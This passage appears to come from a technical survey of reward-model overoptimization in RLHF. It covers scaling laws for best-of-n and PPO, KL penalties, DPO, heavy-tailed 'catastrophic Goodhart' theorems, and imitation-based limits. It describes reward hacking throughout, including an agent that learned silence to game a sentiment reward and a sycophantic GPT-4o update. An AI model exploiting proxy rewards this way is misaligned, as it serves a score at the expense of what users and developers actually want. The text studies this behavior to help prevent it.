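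One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples and a small proxy, best-of-n chose "a sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gold scores vary erratically like this on single prompts, but their averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

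### The fitted curves

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with separate coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and each proxy. They chose both forms by trying candidates on their data. The best-of-n form then passed a real test: they had settled on it with data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right near the start. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ removes this defect, but the resulting curve extrapolated much worse.

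The covariance rule suggests why the square root of KL is a natural scale. On the exponentially reweighted path, a small amount of pressure $\lambda$ raises true value by about $\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r)$ at a KL divergence of about $\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)/2$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives

$$V(\pi_\lambda)-V(\pi_0)\approx\sqrt2\,\rho\,\sigma\,d,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. The early gain is therefore proportional to $d$, and to how well the proxy tracks the true reward on ordinary answers. This calculation says nothing about the later decline.

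Gao and colleagues use variants of Goodhart's law to explain the coefficients. They attribute the difference between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy score to regressional error, and most of $\beta$ to extremal error, meaning failures on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A reader of their online summary doubted that the effects separate so cleanly. Gao, posting as leogao, replied that simple independent noise can be separated out but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

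### Where the peaks lie

The best amount of optimization is where each curve's derivative is zero. For best-of-n, $\alpha-2\beta d=0$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0$, so the peak is at $d=\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$. Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing the values, so the example in the table uses illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

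| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the peak, $d$ | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's KL | $e^2\approx7.4$ times the peak's KL |
| Example: peak | $d=2$, or 4 nats | $d=7.39$, or 55 nats |
| Example: gold score at the peak | 1.00 | 1.48 |
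| Example: whole gain gone | 16 nats | 403 nats |

In the best-of-n example, 4 nats corresponds to about 147 samples. (The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of maximum best-of-n scores gives the formula $\alpha/2\beta$, which is the location of the peak and not its height.)

The location of the reinforcement-learning peak is very sensitive to $\alpha/\beta$, because the ratio appears in an exponent. If developers in the example overestimate the ratio by 10%, at 3.3 instead of 3, they will put the peak at 99 nats instead of 55. But the curve is flat near the top, so training to 99 nats loses only about 6% of the gain. Training to several times the peak's KL loses most or all of it.

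### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies gave higher peaks in true reward. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit the curves for every proxy size with the same $\alpha$ and a $\beta$ that fell as the proxy grew. With a larger proxy, the policy's true reward therefore rose at much the same rate at first but kept rising for longer.

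More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. New data helped more than repeated passes over the same data. Averaged over proxy sizes, the validation loss with 2,000 comparisons was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for guessing. After one pass over 8,000 comparisons, it was 0.655. There was also weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

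Policy size had little effect on overoptimization, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher gold score, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

Reinforcement learning used roughly ten times as much KL as best-of-n in these experiments, according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be far too tight or too loose for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A change to a policy can increase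 KL without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially.

### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

The reinforcement-learning results above come from runs without an explicit KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, but the curves of gold score against KL overlapped for all the penalties. A penalized run that settled at a given KL had about the same gold score as an unpenalized run passing through that KL.

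At a given KL, penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized runs, but their gold scores were not measurably higher. The higher proxy scores are expected if the penalty brings training closer to the exact solution of the penalized objective, because that solution has the highest proxy score for its KL.

Both a penalty like this and early stopping preserve more true value than unlimited optimization. But the penalty is no better than stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment, and a penalized run takes more training steps to reach the same KL. Developers still have to find the right amount of optimization, because choosing the penalty's strength is the same problem as choosing when to stop. The penalty also makes the proxy score a worse guide to the gold score, since the gap between them is larger at every KL.

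If the penalty can't raise the curve, developers have to improve the reward or change the training algorithm. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues on general grounds that correcting the proxy reward is the more direct remedy, because maximizing an imperfect proxy over a smaller set of policies still optimizes a misspecified objective.

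Policies with equal gold scores can still differ. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that penalized training learned something different, as its higher proxy scores show. The choice between a penalty and early stopping could still matter to someone who cares about how a model generalizes, and not only about its average reward.

### Why the result may depend on algorithm and tuning

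Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, most of which they left at their defaults. In the online discussion, leogao added that some other settings had not produced the same behavior, although other environments had. He also said the authors were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. The claim of equivalence also rests on a visual comparison of the curves, which overlap, and Gao and colleagues did not measure the distance between the policies.

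The unpenalized runs were also restricted, because PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which indirectly slows its movement away from the base policy. Gao and colleagues were thus comparing PPO's limit plus an explicit penalty with PPO's limit alone. They say they do not know why the indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

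The equivalence should also fail if the proxy is good enough. A reader argued in the same discussion that if the proxy nearly matches the gold model, a higher proxy score at the same KL must mean a higher gold score too. Gao guessed that the extra steps in penalized runs might exploit the proxy further, an effect that would disappear as proxies improved.

Later experiments suggest that the relationship between KL and gold score does depend on how training uses the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed penalty with one that weakened in each round of training, and with *reference resets*, which periodically replace the penalty's reference policy with the current policy. The weakening penalty did notably better than the fixed one, and resets did better still. According to the paper, resets help because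 they keep the policy close to where the reward model was reliable in the previous round. Training for more steps between resets also improved the trade-off between KL and gold reward.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that restricts the policy to answers resembling the reward model's training data. With the KL penalties, gold reward kept rising only close to the initial policy, while the other method avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences. The paper's explanation is that the region where the reward model is accurate is not a ball around the initial policy, so limiting distance from that policy is a poor way to keep within the region.

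Training methods can also move policies along different paths under the same restriction. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gave the policy more frequent reward signals within an answer and reached higher reward than standard RLHF at almost every KL. It measured reward with the reward model's own score, which in Gao and colleagues' experiment could rise without any gain in gold score, so this is weak evidence about true value. The paper also found a more relevant practical difference between penalties and early stopping. In the standard run, KL overshot and then came back down as the run converged, so a rule that halts training at a KL threshold could have stopped it too soon.

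In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert states without qualification that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but requires more training steps. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' result, and Lambert cites no experiment for it. The safest reading is that a fixed penalty did not change the curve in one PPO setup, and that other ways of restricting the policy can change it.

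### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) starts from the solution to the KL-penalized objective, $\pi_\lambda\propto\pi_0e^{\lambda\hat r}$, and solves it for the reward:

$$\hat r(y)=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the policy directly to people's choices. This method has no separate proxy to exploit and generates no new answers during training, so one might hope that overoptimization would disappear.

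In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in algorithms that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions, each at seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. As the KL budget grew, this win rate rose and then fell. Many runs did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same comparisons can't have caused their decline.

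The smallest model reached high KL divergences and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. A length penalty, meant to stop the models from exploiting a preference for longer answers, changed the curve but did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data support a rise and fall on the scale of $d$ but don't show which formula is right.

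Rafailov and colleagues think this happens because the training objective constrains the policy too little. Suppose there are three possible answers, the base policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one favoring the first answer and one the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the first two probabilities and is lowest when they are equal. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two answers therefore has the same loss as one that puts nearly all of it on the third answer, which nobody has judged, and splits the rest evenly. In an artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The KL penalty is part of DPO's derivation, but the loss applies it only to answers in the dataset, so it doesn't reliably keep the policy near the base policy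 on other answers.

Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred had much relation to the win rate.

### Later measurements

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what would happen if developers refitted the reward model during training. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ and the coefficients stay constant, the total gold score is

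$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Refitting thus adds $\beta d\log k$, with diminishing returns: the second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$ and the fourth only $0.29\,\beta d$.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* provides a rough test of the prediction, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxies with 70 and 160 million parameters. After one round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds it stayed positive, and the leveling off after three rounds is consistent with a logarithm. But the best results came from restarting each round at the base policy and training the reward model on all the comparisons so far. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy, and the variant that did this performed worst. It overoptimized early and never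 recovered, partly because its outputs had lost their variety. The prediction therefore depends on stopping each round before overoptimization sets in.

The most recent of these studies, by Aouad and colleagues, whose formula for a KL budget appeared earlier, uses much stronger models. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, this peak grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This fit explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit in $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit remained good with larger proxies and when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

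The square-root law describes the trend with data size that Gao and colleagues could not determine, although a line in $\log M$ fits nearly as well (99.0%), and slightly better in the noisy tests with the smallest proxy. If the law holds beyond the tested range, matching the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require increasing the data to about 1.2 billion comparisons. The study reweighted or selected existing samples and trained no policies, so it does not retest the finding about KL penalties.

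There is less evidence from experiments closer to human judgment. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a set of human preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one model and scored it with both. According to Lambert, gains on the first model stopped transferring to the second at about 150,000 training samples. Because both halves came from the same pool of preferences, this comparison can't reveal errors common to the whole pool.

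The lighter best-of-n tests described earlier rarely showed a rise and fall on tasks with checkable answers. Nobody appears to have repeated the penalty experiment with current models and human judges.

### The gold model is also a model

The main weakness of the synthetic design is that the gold score is not what people want. leogao distinguishes three gaps in RLHF: the reward model may fail on answers unlike its training data, it may fit even the training data imperfectly, and the data may misrepresent what people intended. The experiments include the first two gaps but not the third, which the authors think may contain most of the difficulty.

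In the riddle example, the series ends at 30,000 samples, where best-of-n chose an answer about a pothole. The gold model gave this answer 0.55, its highest score in the series, but gave the correct answer, "a sponge", only 0.48.

Errors that the proxy and gold models share will always look like improvements. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are substantially correlated with one another, and theirs all had the same architecture. The measured curves may therefore peak later and fall more gently than a curve based on human judgment would. They also say that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the fitted laws may not hold for models that can. The far end of the curves is also doubtful because the gold model is scoring answers there that differ from those it learned from, and its errors could make the scores too high or too low.

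Using people instead of a gold model does not fully solve the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert recounts that the new version endorsed almost anything users said, and that OpenAI withdrew it within days. It had scored well on offline benchmarks, and the users who tried it in a comparison test had preferred it. Some expert testers had said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

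## When a KL limit protects true value and when it does not

Developers who limit the KL divergence from the base policy are assuming that the proxy is accurate enough for policies nearby. The curves in the previous section show how well this worked for particular models. What a limit guarantees in general depends on how large the proxy's errors are and how often the base policy produces the outputs that have them. To keep these apart, write the proxy as the true reward plus an error:

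$$\hat r(y)=r(y)+x(y).$$

### Bounded errors

A limit of $K$ nats lets a policy do with certainty anything that the base policy does with probability at least $e^{-K}$. This threshold is about 1 in 7 for 2 nats, 1 in 22,000 for 10 nats and 1 in 485 million for 20 nats.

If every error lies in an interval of width $M$, even such a policy can only mislead so much. Call the difference between proxy value and true value, $\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)$, the *proxy gap*. It is the policy's average error, and Wahi bounds how much it can change:

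$$\left|\left(\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\right)-\left(\hat V(\pi_0)-V(\pi_0)\right)\right|\le M\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{2}}.$$

The proof has two steps. Changing the policy changes the average of a quantity with range $M$ by at most $M$ times the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of outputs. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

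True value must therefore have risen if the proxy has gained more than $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Developers who know a bound on the errors can use this to certify an improvement without seeing the true reward. On the exponentially reweighted path, a small KL divergence $K$ raises the proxy by about $\hat\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Developers can therefore certify an improvement near the start of the path if $\hat\sigma$ exceeds $M/2$.

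The bound is usually loose. Under proxy A in the five-output example, the errors range from $-0.1$ to $0.9$, so $M=1$. Best-of-8 has a KL divergence of 1.11 nats, which gives a bound of 0.75 on how much the gap can widen, but the gap widens by only 0.10. At 2 nats or more, the bound is uninformative because it is at least $M$, and the gap can never widen by more than $M$. Most of the language-model experiments in the previous section went well past 2 nats.

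A smaller KL divergence from the base policy doesn't imply a smaller gap between proxy and true value either. In an example of Wahi's, the base policy produces three worthless outputs equally often, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. A policy that favors the first output has a divergence of 0.280 nats and a gap of 0.15, while one that favors the second has a divergence of only 0.013 nats but a gap of 0.4.

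The same inequality applies to the true reward. If that reward has range $R$, a KL limit of 0.02 nats keeps true value within $0.1R$ of the base policy's, however bad the proxy is. The limit also prevents any gain larger than $0.1R$.

### The price of a rare high score

Without a bound on the errors, the question becomes how much KL a policy must spend to reach extreme scores. Suppose a policy copies the base policy, except that with probability $\epsilon$ it produces outputs with proxy score $u$. The base policy produces these with a much smaller probability $p$, and its average score is zero. The policy's proxy value is then about $\epsilon u$. Its KL cost is about

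$$\epsilon\log\frac{\epsilon}{p},$$

because the log-ratio on the favored outputs is $\log(\epsilon/p)$ and they occur with probability $\epsilon$. The other outputs become slightly less likely, which changes the total by only about $-\epsilon$.

Now let $u$ grow and choose $\epsilon=1/\sqrt u$, so that the gain is $\sqrt u$. If $p$ falls as a power of the score, $p=u^{-a}$, the cost is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt u}\log\frac{u^{a}}{\sqrt u}=\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\frac{\log u}{\sqrt u},$$

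which goes to zero while the gain grows without limit. If $p$ falls exponentially, $p=e^{-u}$, the cost is $\epsilon(u+\log\epsilon)$, which is nearly the same as the gain.

| Proxy score $u$ | Probability $\epsilon$ | Proxy gain | KL cost if $p=u^{-3}$ | KL cost if $p=e^{-u}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.15 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.23 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.035 | 1,000 |

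Each unit of proxy reward requires roughly $\log(1/p)/u$ nats of KL divergence. As $u$ grows, this ratio rises for a normal distribution, stays constant for an exponential distribution, and falls to zero for a power law. It falls to zero exactly when the distribution's upper tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. Such a distribution is called *heavy-tailed*, and any other is *light-tailed*.

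### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem based on this arithmetic. If the proxy's scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then however high the target and however small the KL limit, some policy within the limit has a mean proxy score above the target. The paper shows that the theorem covers language models, which build an answer by appending tokens and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. The required policy multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its score, so none of its KL divergence comes from other changes.

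If the true reward is light-tailed, however, true value must approach the base policy's as the KL divergence goes to zero. So there are policies whose proxy value grows without limit while their true value ends up no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The result does not assume that the error and the true reward are independent.

The theorem predicts the loss of all benefit, not the active harm that the name suggests. Harm at small KL also requires the true reward to have a heavy lower tail, meaning that the base policy very occasionally does something disastrous. By the same arithmetic, a policy close to the base policy can then lose an unlimited amount of true value.

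Other ways of optimizing have the same weakness. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the base average as the threshold rises. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a huge error, which carries no information about the true reward. Gui and colleagues find the same return for best-of-n, and it is faster when the tail is heavier.

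These results show which policies exist, but training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the KL-penalized objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy value and KL would both grow, which would allow true value to grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL cap. They argue informally that once the proxy value is large, an optimizer under a cap gains more by making its exploits more extreme than by preserving the quality of its ordinary answers.

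Clipping the proxy to a fixed range rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can reduce true value when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Clipped rewards would give it no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### When a looser limit is better

If the error is independent of the true reward and both have light enough tails, a KL limit only gets in the way. Exponential reweighting multiplies each output's probability by

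$$e^{\lambda\hat r}=e^{\lambda r}\,e^{\lambda x},$$

so $r$ and $x$ remain independent at every pressure $\lambda$. The true reward has the same distribution as if the optimizer had been maximizing it directly. In terms of the covariance rule, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r)$ equals the variance of $r$, which is never negative.

Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the true reward has no upper bound. The printed theorem omits the independence assumption, but their discussion makes clear that it is required. The theorem also requires tails lighter than every exponential, although their definition counts an exponential tail as light. With an exponential tail, the gain from rarer outputs is proportional to the KL penalty, so once the penalty is weighted lightly enough, moving to even rarer outputs always raises the objective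 and no best policy exists.

For normal distributions, the previous section's approximation for the early gain in true value, $\rho\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at a KL divergence of $K$, is exact at any $K$. Error in the proxy therefore slows the gain in true value but never reverses it. For example, an error with the same variance as the true reward gives a correlation $\rho$ of 0.71 between proxy and true reward, so reaching a given true value takes twice as much KL as with a perfect proxy.

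### Light-tailed errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward, and they show that a seemingly mild relaxation breaks the result. Let the true reward be normal with variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between $-1$ and 1, and zero otherwise. It has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward, yet selecting for ever higher proxy scores does not raise true value indefinitely, because mediocre outputs with large errors are far more common than excellent outputs. (They give the limiting true value as 0. It is actually 1, because among the mediocre outputs the best ones need the smallest errors.)

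Evidence from current reward models suggests a similar dependence. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six open reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. When they do, and both groups' scores are normally distributed, increasing n at first makes best-of-n more accurate, because correct answers have the higher mean, but eventually makes it pick a wrong answer almost every time, because wrong answers have the wider spread.

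The same thing happens under a KL penalty. Let correct and wrong answers have mean scores $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. Exponential reweighting changes the log-odds of a correct answer by

$$\lambda(\mu_c-\mu_w)-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\left(\sigma_w^2-\sigma_c^2\right).$$

The first term dominates under light pressure and the second under heavy pressure. For example, suppose half of the base policy's answers are correct, with $\mu_c=1$, $\mu_w=0$, $\sigma_c=1$ and $\sigma_w=1.5$.

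| Pressure $\lambda$ | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 50% |
| 3 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 7% |

In this example, a KL limit of half a nat would be ideal and one of 10 nats would be disastrous, although no tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues also use this kind of dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline even though open reward models appear to be light-tailed. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

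### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because the theorem concerns scores under a realistic base policy.

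Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that maximize Starling's score. The best one scored only 2.24, and its probability under Llama was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. With the same KL divergence, a policy could always give one of the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's answers.

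This is good evidence that reaching rare high scores under these models required a large KL divergence, but it is indirect evidence about the models' errors. A light-tailed proxy could in principle combine a heavy-tailed true reward with a heavy-tailed error that cancels it, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a more powerful search might find exploits that require less KL divergence.

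A more recent reward model gives similar results. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a Skywork reward model's scores on answers to competition mathematics questions. The score distributions were irregular overall, but the top fifth of each fitted a normal curve well.

However, tail estimates are easy to get wrong. The *tail index* is positive for power laws and zero for unbounded tails that fall exponentially or faster. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) obtained values of 0.9 to 1.2 from a toxicity classifier's probabilities, which would mean extremely heavy tails. When Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the values were close to zero or slightly negative. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, two versions of a model appeared to differ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.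 Zhou did not test reward models, but points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable when the tail cutoff changed.

Converting to log-odds doesn't change rankings, so tail weight depends partly on the scale developers choose for the proxy. That choice affects a KL penalty but not best-of-n. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), for example, estimates a tail index for each prompt from scores between 0 and 1. On that scale, the index measures how closely scores cluster near the maximum. Scores with a fixed maximum can't produce catastrophic Goodhart, whatever the index is.

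In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the dependence on scale to create heavy tails. They raised the magnitude of a proxy's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept the sign, which preserves every ranking. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a KL penalty and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. As the policy moved away from the base policy, the proxy score generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Penalties that weigh large probability ratios more heavily than KL does, including a close relative of the chi-squared divergence, mostly prevented the collapse.

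In a second experiment, they trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by passing it token codes directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Another reward model's score rose and then fell. An optimizer may therefore encounter more extreme scores than tests on ordinary text suggest. However, this attack gave the policy unusual access, and the condition in Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns the base policy, not a trained one.

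### The reference policy is also learned

So far the base policy has been a reference that developers trust. In practice, developers usually trust the behavior of people, and the base policy is a learned imitation of that behavior. If a reference never produces some output, neither does any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. But a language model gives at least a tiny probability to practically every text, so the imitation doesn't provide this protection.

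*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL limit to such an imitator can permit actions that the people it imitates would never take. Training makes the imitator give reasonable probability to whatever the trusted demonstrator does, but does not reliably make it rule out what the demonstrator never does. Suppose the imitator takes an action 1% of the time that the demonstrator never takes, and otherwise matches the demonstrator. The demonstrator's KL divergence from the imitator is then only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator.

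To find out whether a better learner would make such mistakes negligible, Cohen and colleagues study an ideal one, a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the proxy. Both fit the data so far equally well, so if the variant's program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.

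A policy can exploit this by behaving normally until the event and then pursuing the proxy as the variants predict. Its total KL divergence is at most $\Delta\log 2$ nats, or about 14 nats for 20 extra bits. The extra program has to describe the event, the proxy and the target level of proxy value, and all three descriptions can be short. The bound doesn't depend on how long the new behavior lasts or on how safe the demonstrator was. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred, and the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

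The theorem shows that such a policy exists within a modest KL budget. The policy is dangerous only if near-optimal pursuit of the proxy is dangerous, which Cohen and colleagues assume for very capable agents. The ideal imitator cannot be computed, so the researchers used a language model to test whether part of the argument applies in practice.

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the agent played a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, generated the student's lines and served as the base policy. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by another model. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode. Cohen and colleagues enforced this budget as a hard limit because a fixed penalty either failed to restrain the agent once it found a high-reward strategy or kept it from learning at all.

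With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then also said nothing, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, after which more silence was likely under the base policy and added very little KL. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior but could not always sustain it. When episodes were longer but the total budget was the same, the average KL per token was lower, yet the agent was silent about as often with 10 nats and more often with 20. A small KL per token therefore doesn't ensure familiar behavior over a whole conversation.

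GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose the base policy's transcripts over those of the agent with a 10-nat KL limit in 84.7% of comparisons, and over those of the agent with a 20-nat limit in 88.7%. It chose the 10-nat agent's transcripts over the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. The tighter limit preserved more quality, but even the 10-nat agent was worse than the base policy.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the imitator's errors than about how much the KL budget permits, because ten nats would permit behavior with a probability of 1 in 22,000 even if the imitator were perfect. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that so many real conversations contain a persistently silent teacher, but they did not measure how often this happens. They also acknowledge that silence happened to be simple, so the experiment does not support their claim that near-optimal behavior is simple in general.

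As a remedy, they propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator. If the true demonstrator is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit to this imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit to the demonstrator, and it rules out any action the demonstrator never takes.

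However, the hypotheses may disagree so much that no action has a useful probability, and the agent then has to ask a person for help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the probability of asking falls toward zero over time. They also accept that staying close to human behavior could keep an agent from surpassing it. Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a small ensemble of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

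## Which divergence to penalize: actions or visited states, KL or chi-squared

In RLHF, a KL limit controls how often a language model gives each answer. In longer tasks, an agent's actions also affect which situations it meets later, so developers have to choose whether to penalize changes in its actions or changes in the states it visits. They also have to choose how heavily to penalize behavior that is rare under the base policy. KL penalizes it so lightly that a heavy-tailed proxy can rise without limit while the KL penalty stays close to zero. Developers can base both choices on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's behavior.

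### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, bases its definition of a proxy on how designers choose one. Someone who rewards cars for average speed is thinking of ordinary traffic, where higher speeds mean shorter commutes. The paper therefore counts a reward as a proxy only if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Proxy B in the five-output example doesn't qualify because its correlation is negative. The paper defines "reward hacking" narrowly, as when a policy optimized for the proxy has less true value than the base policy.

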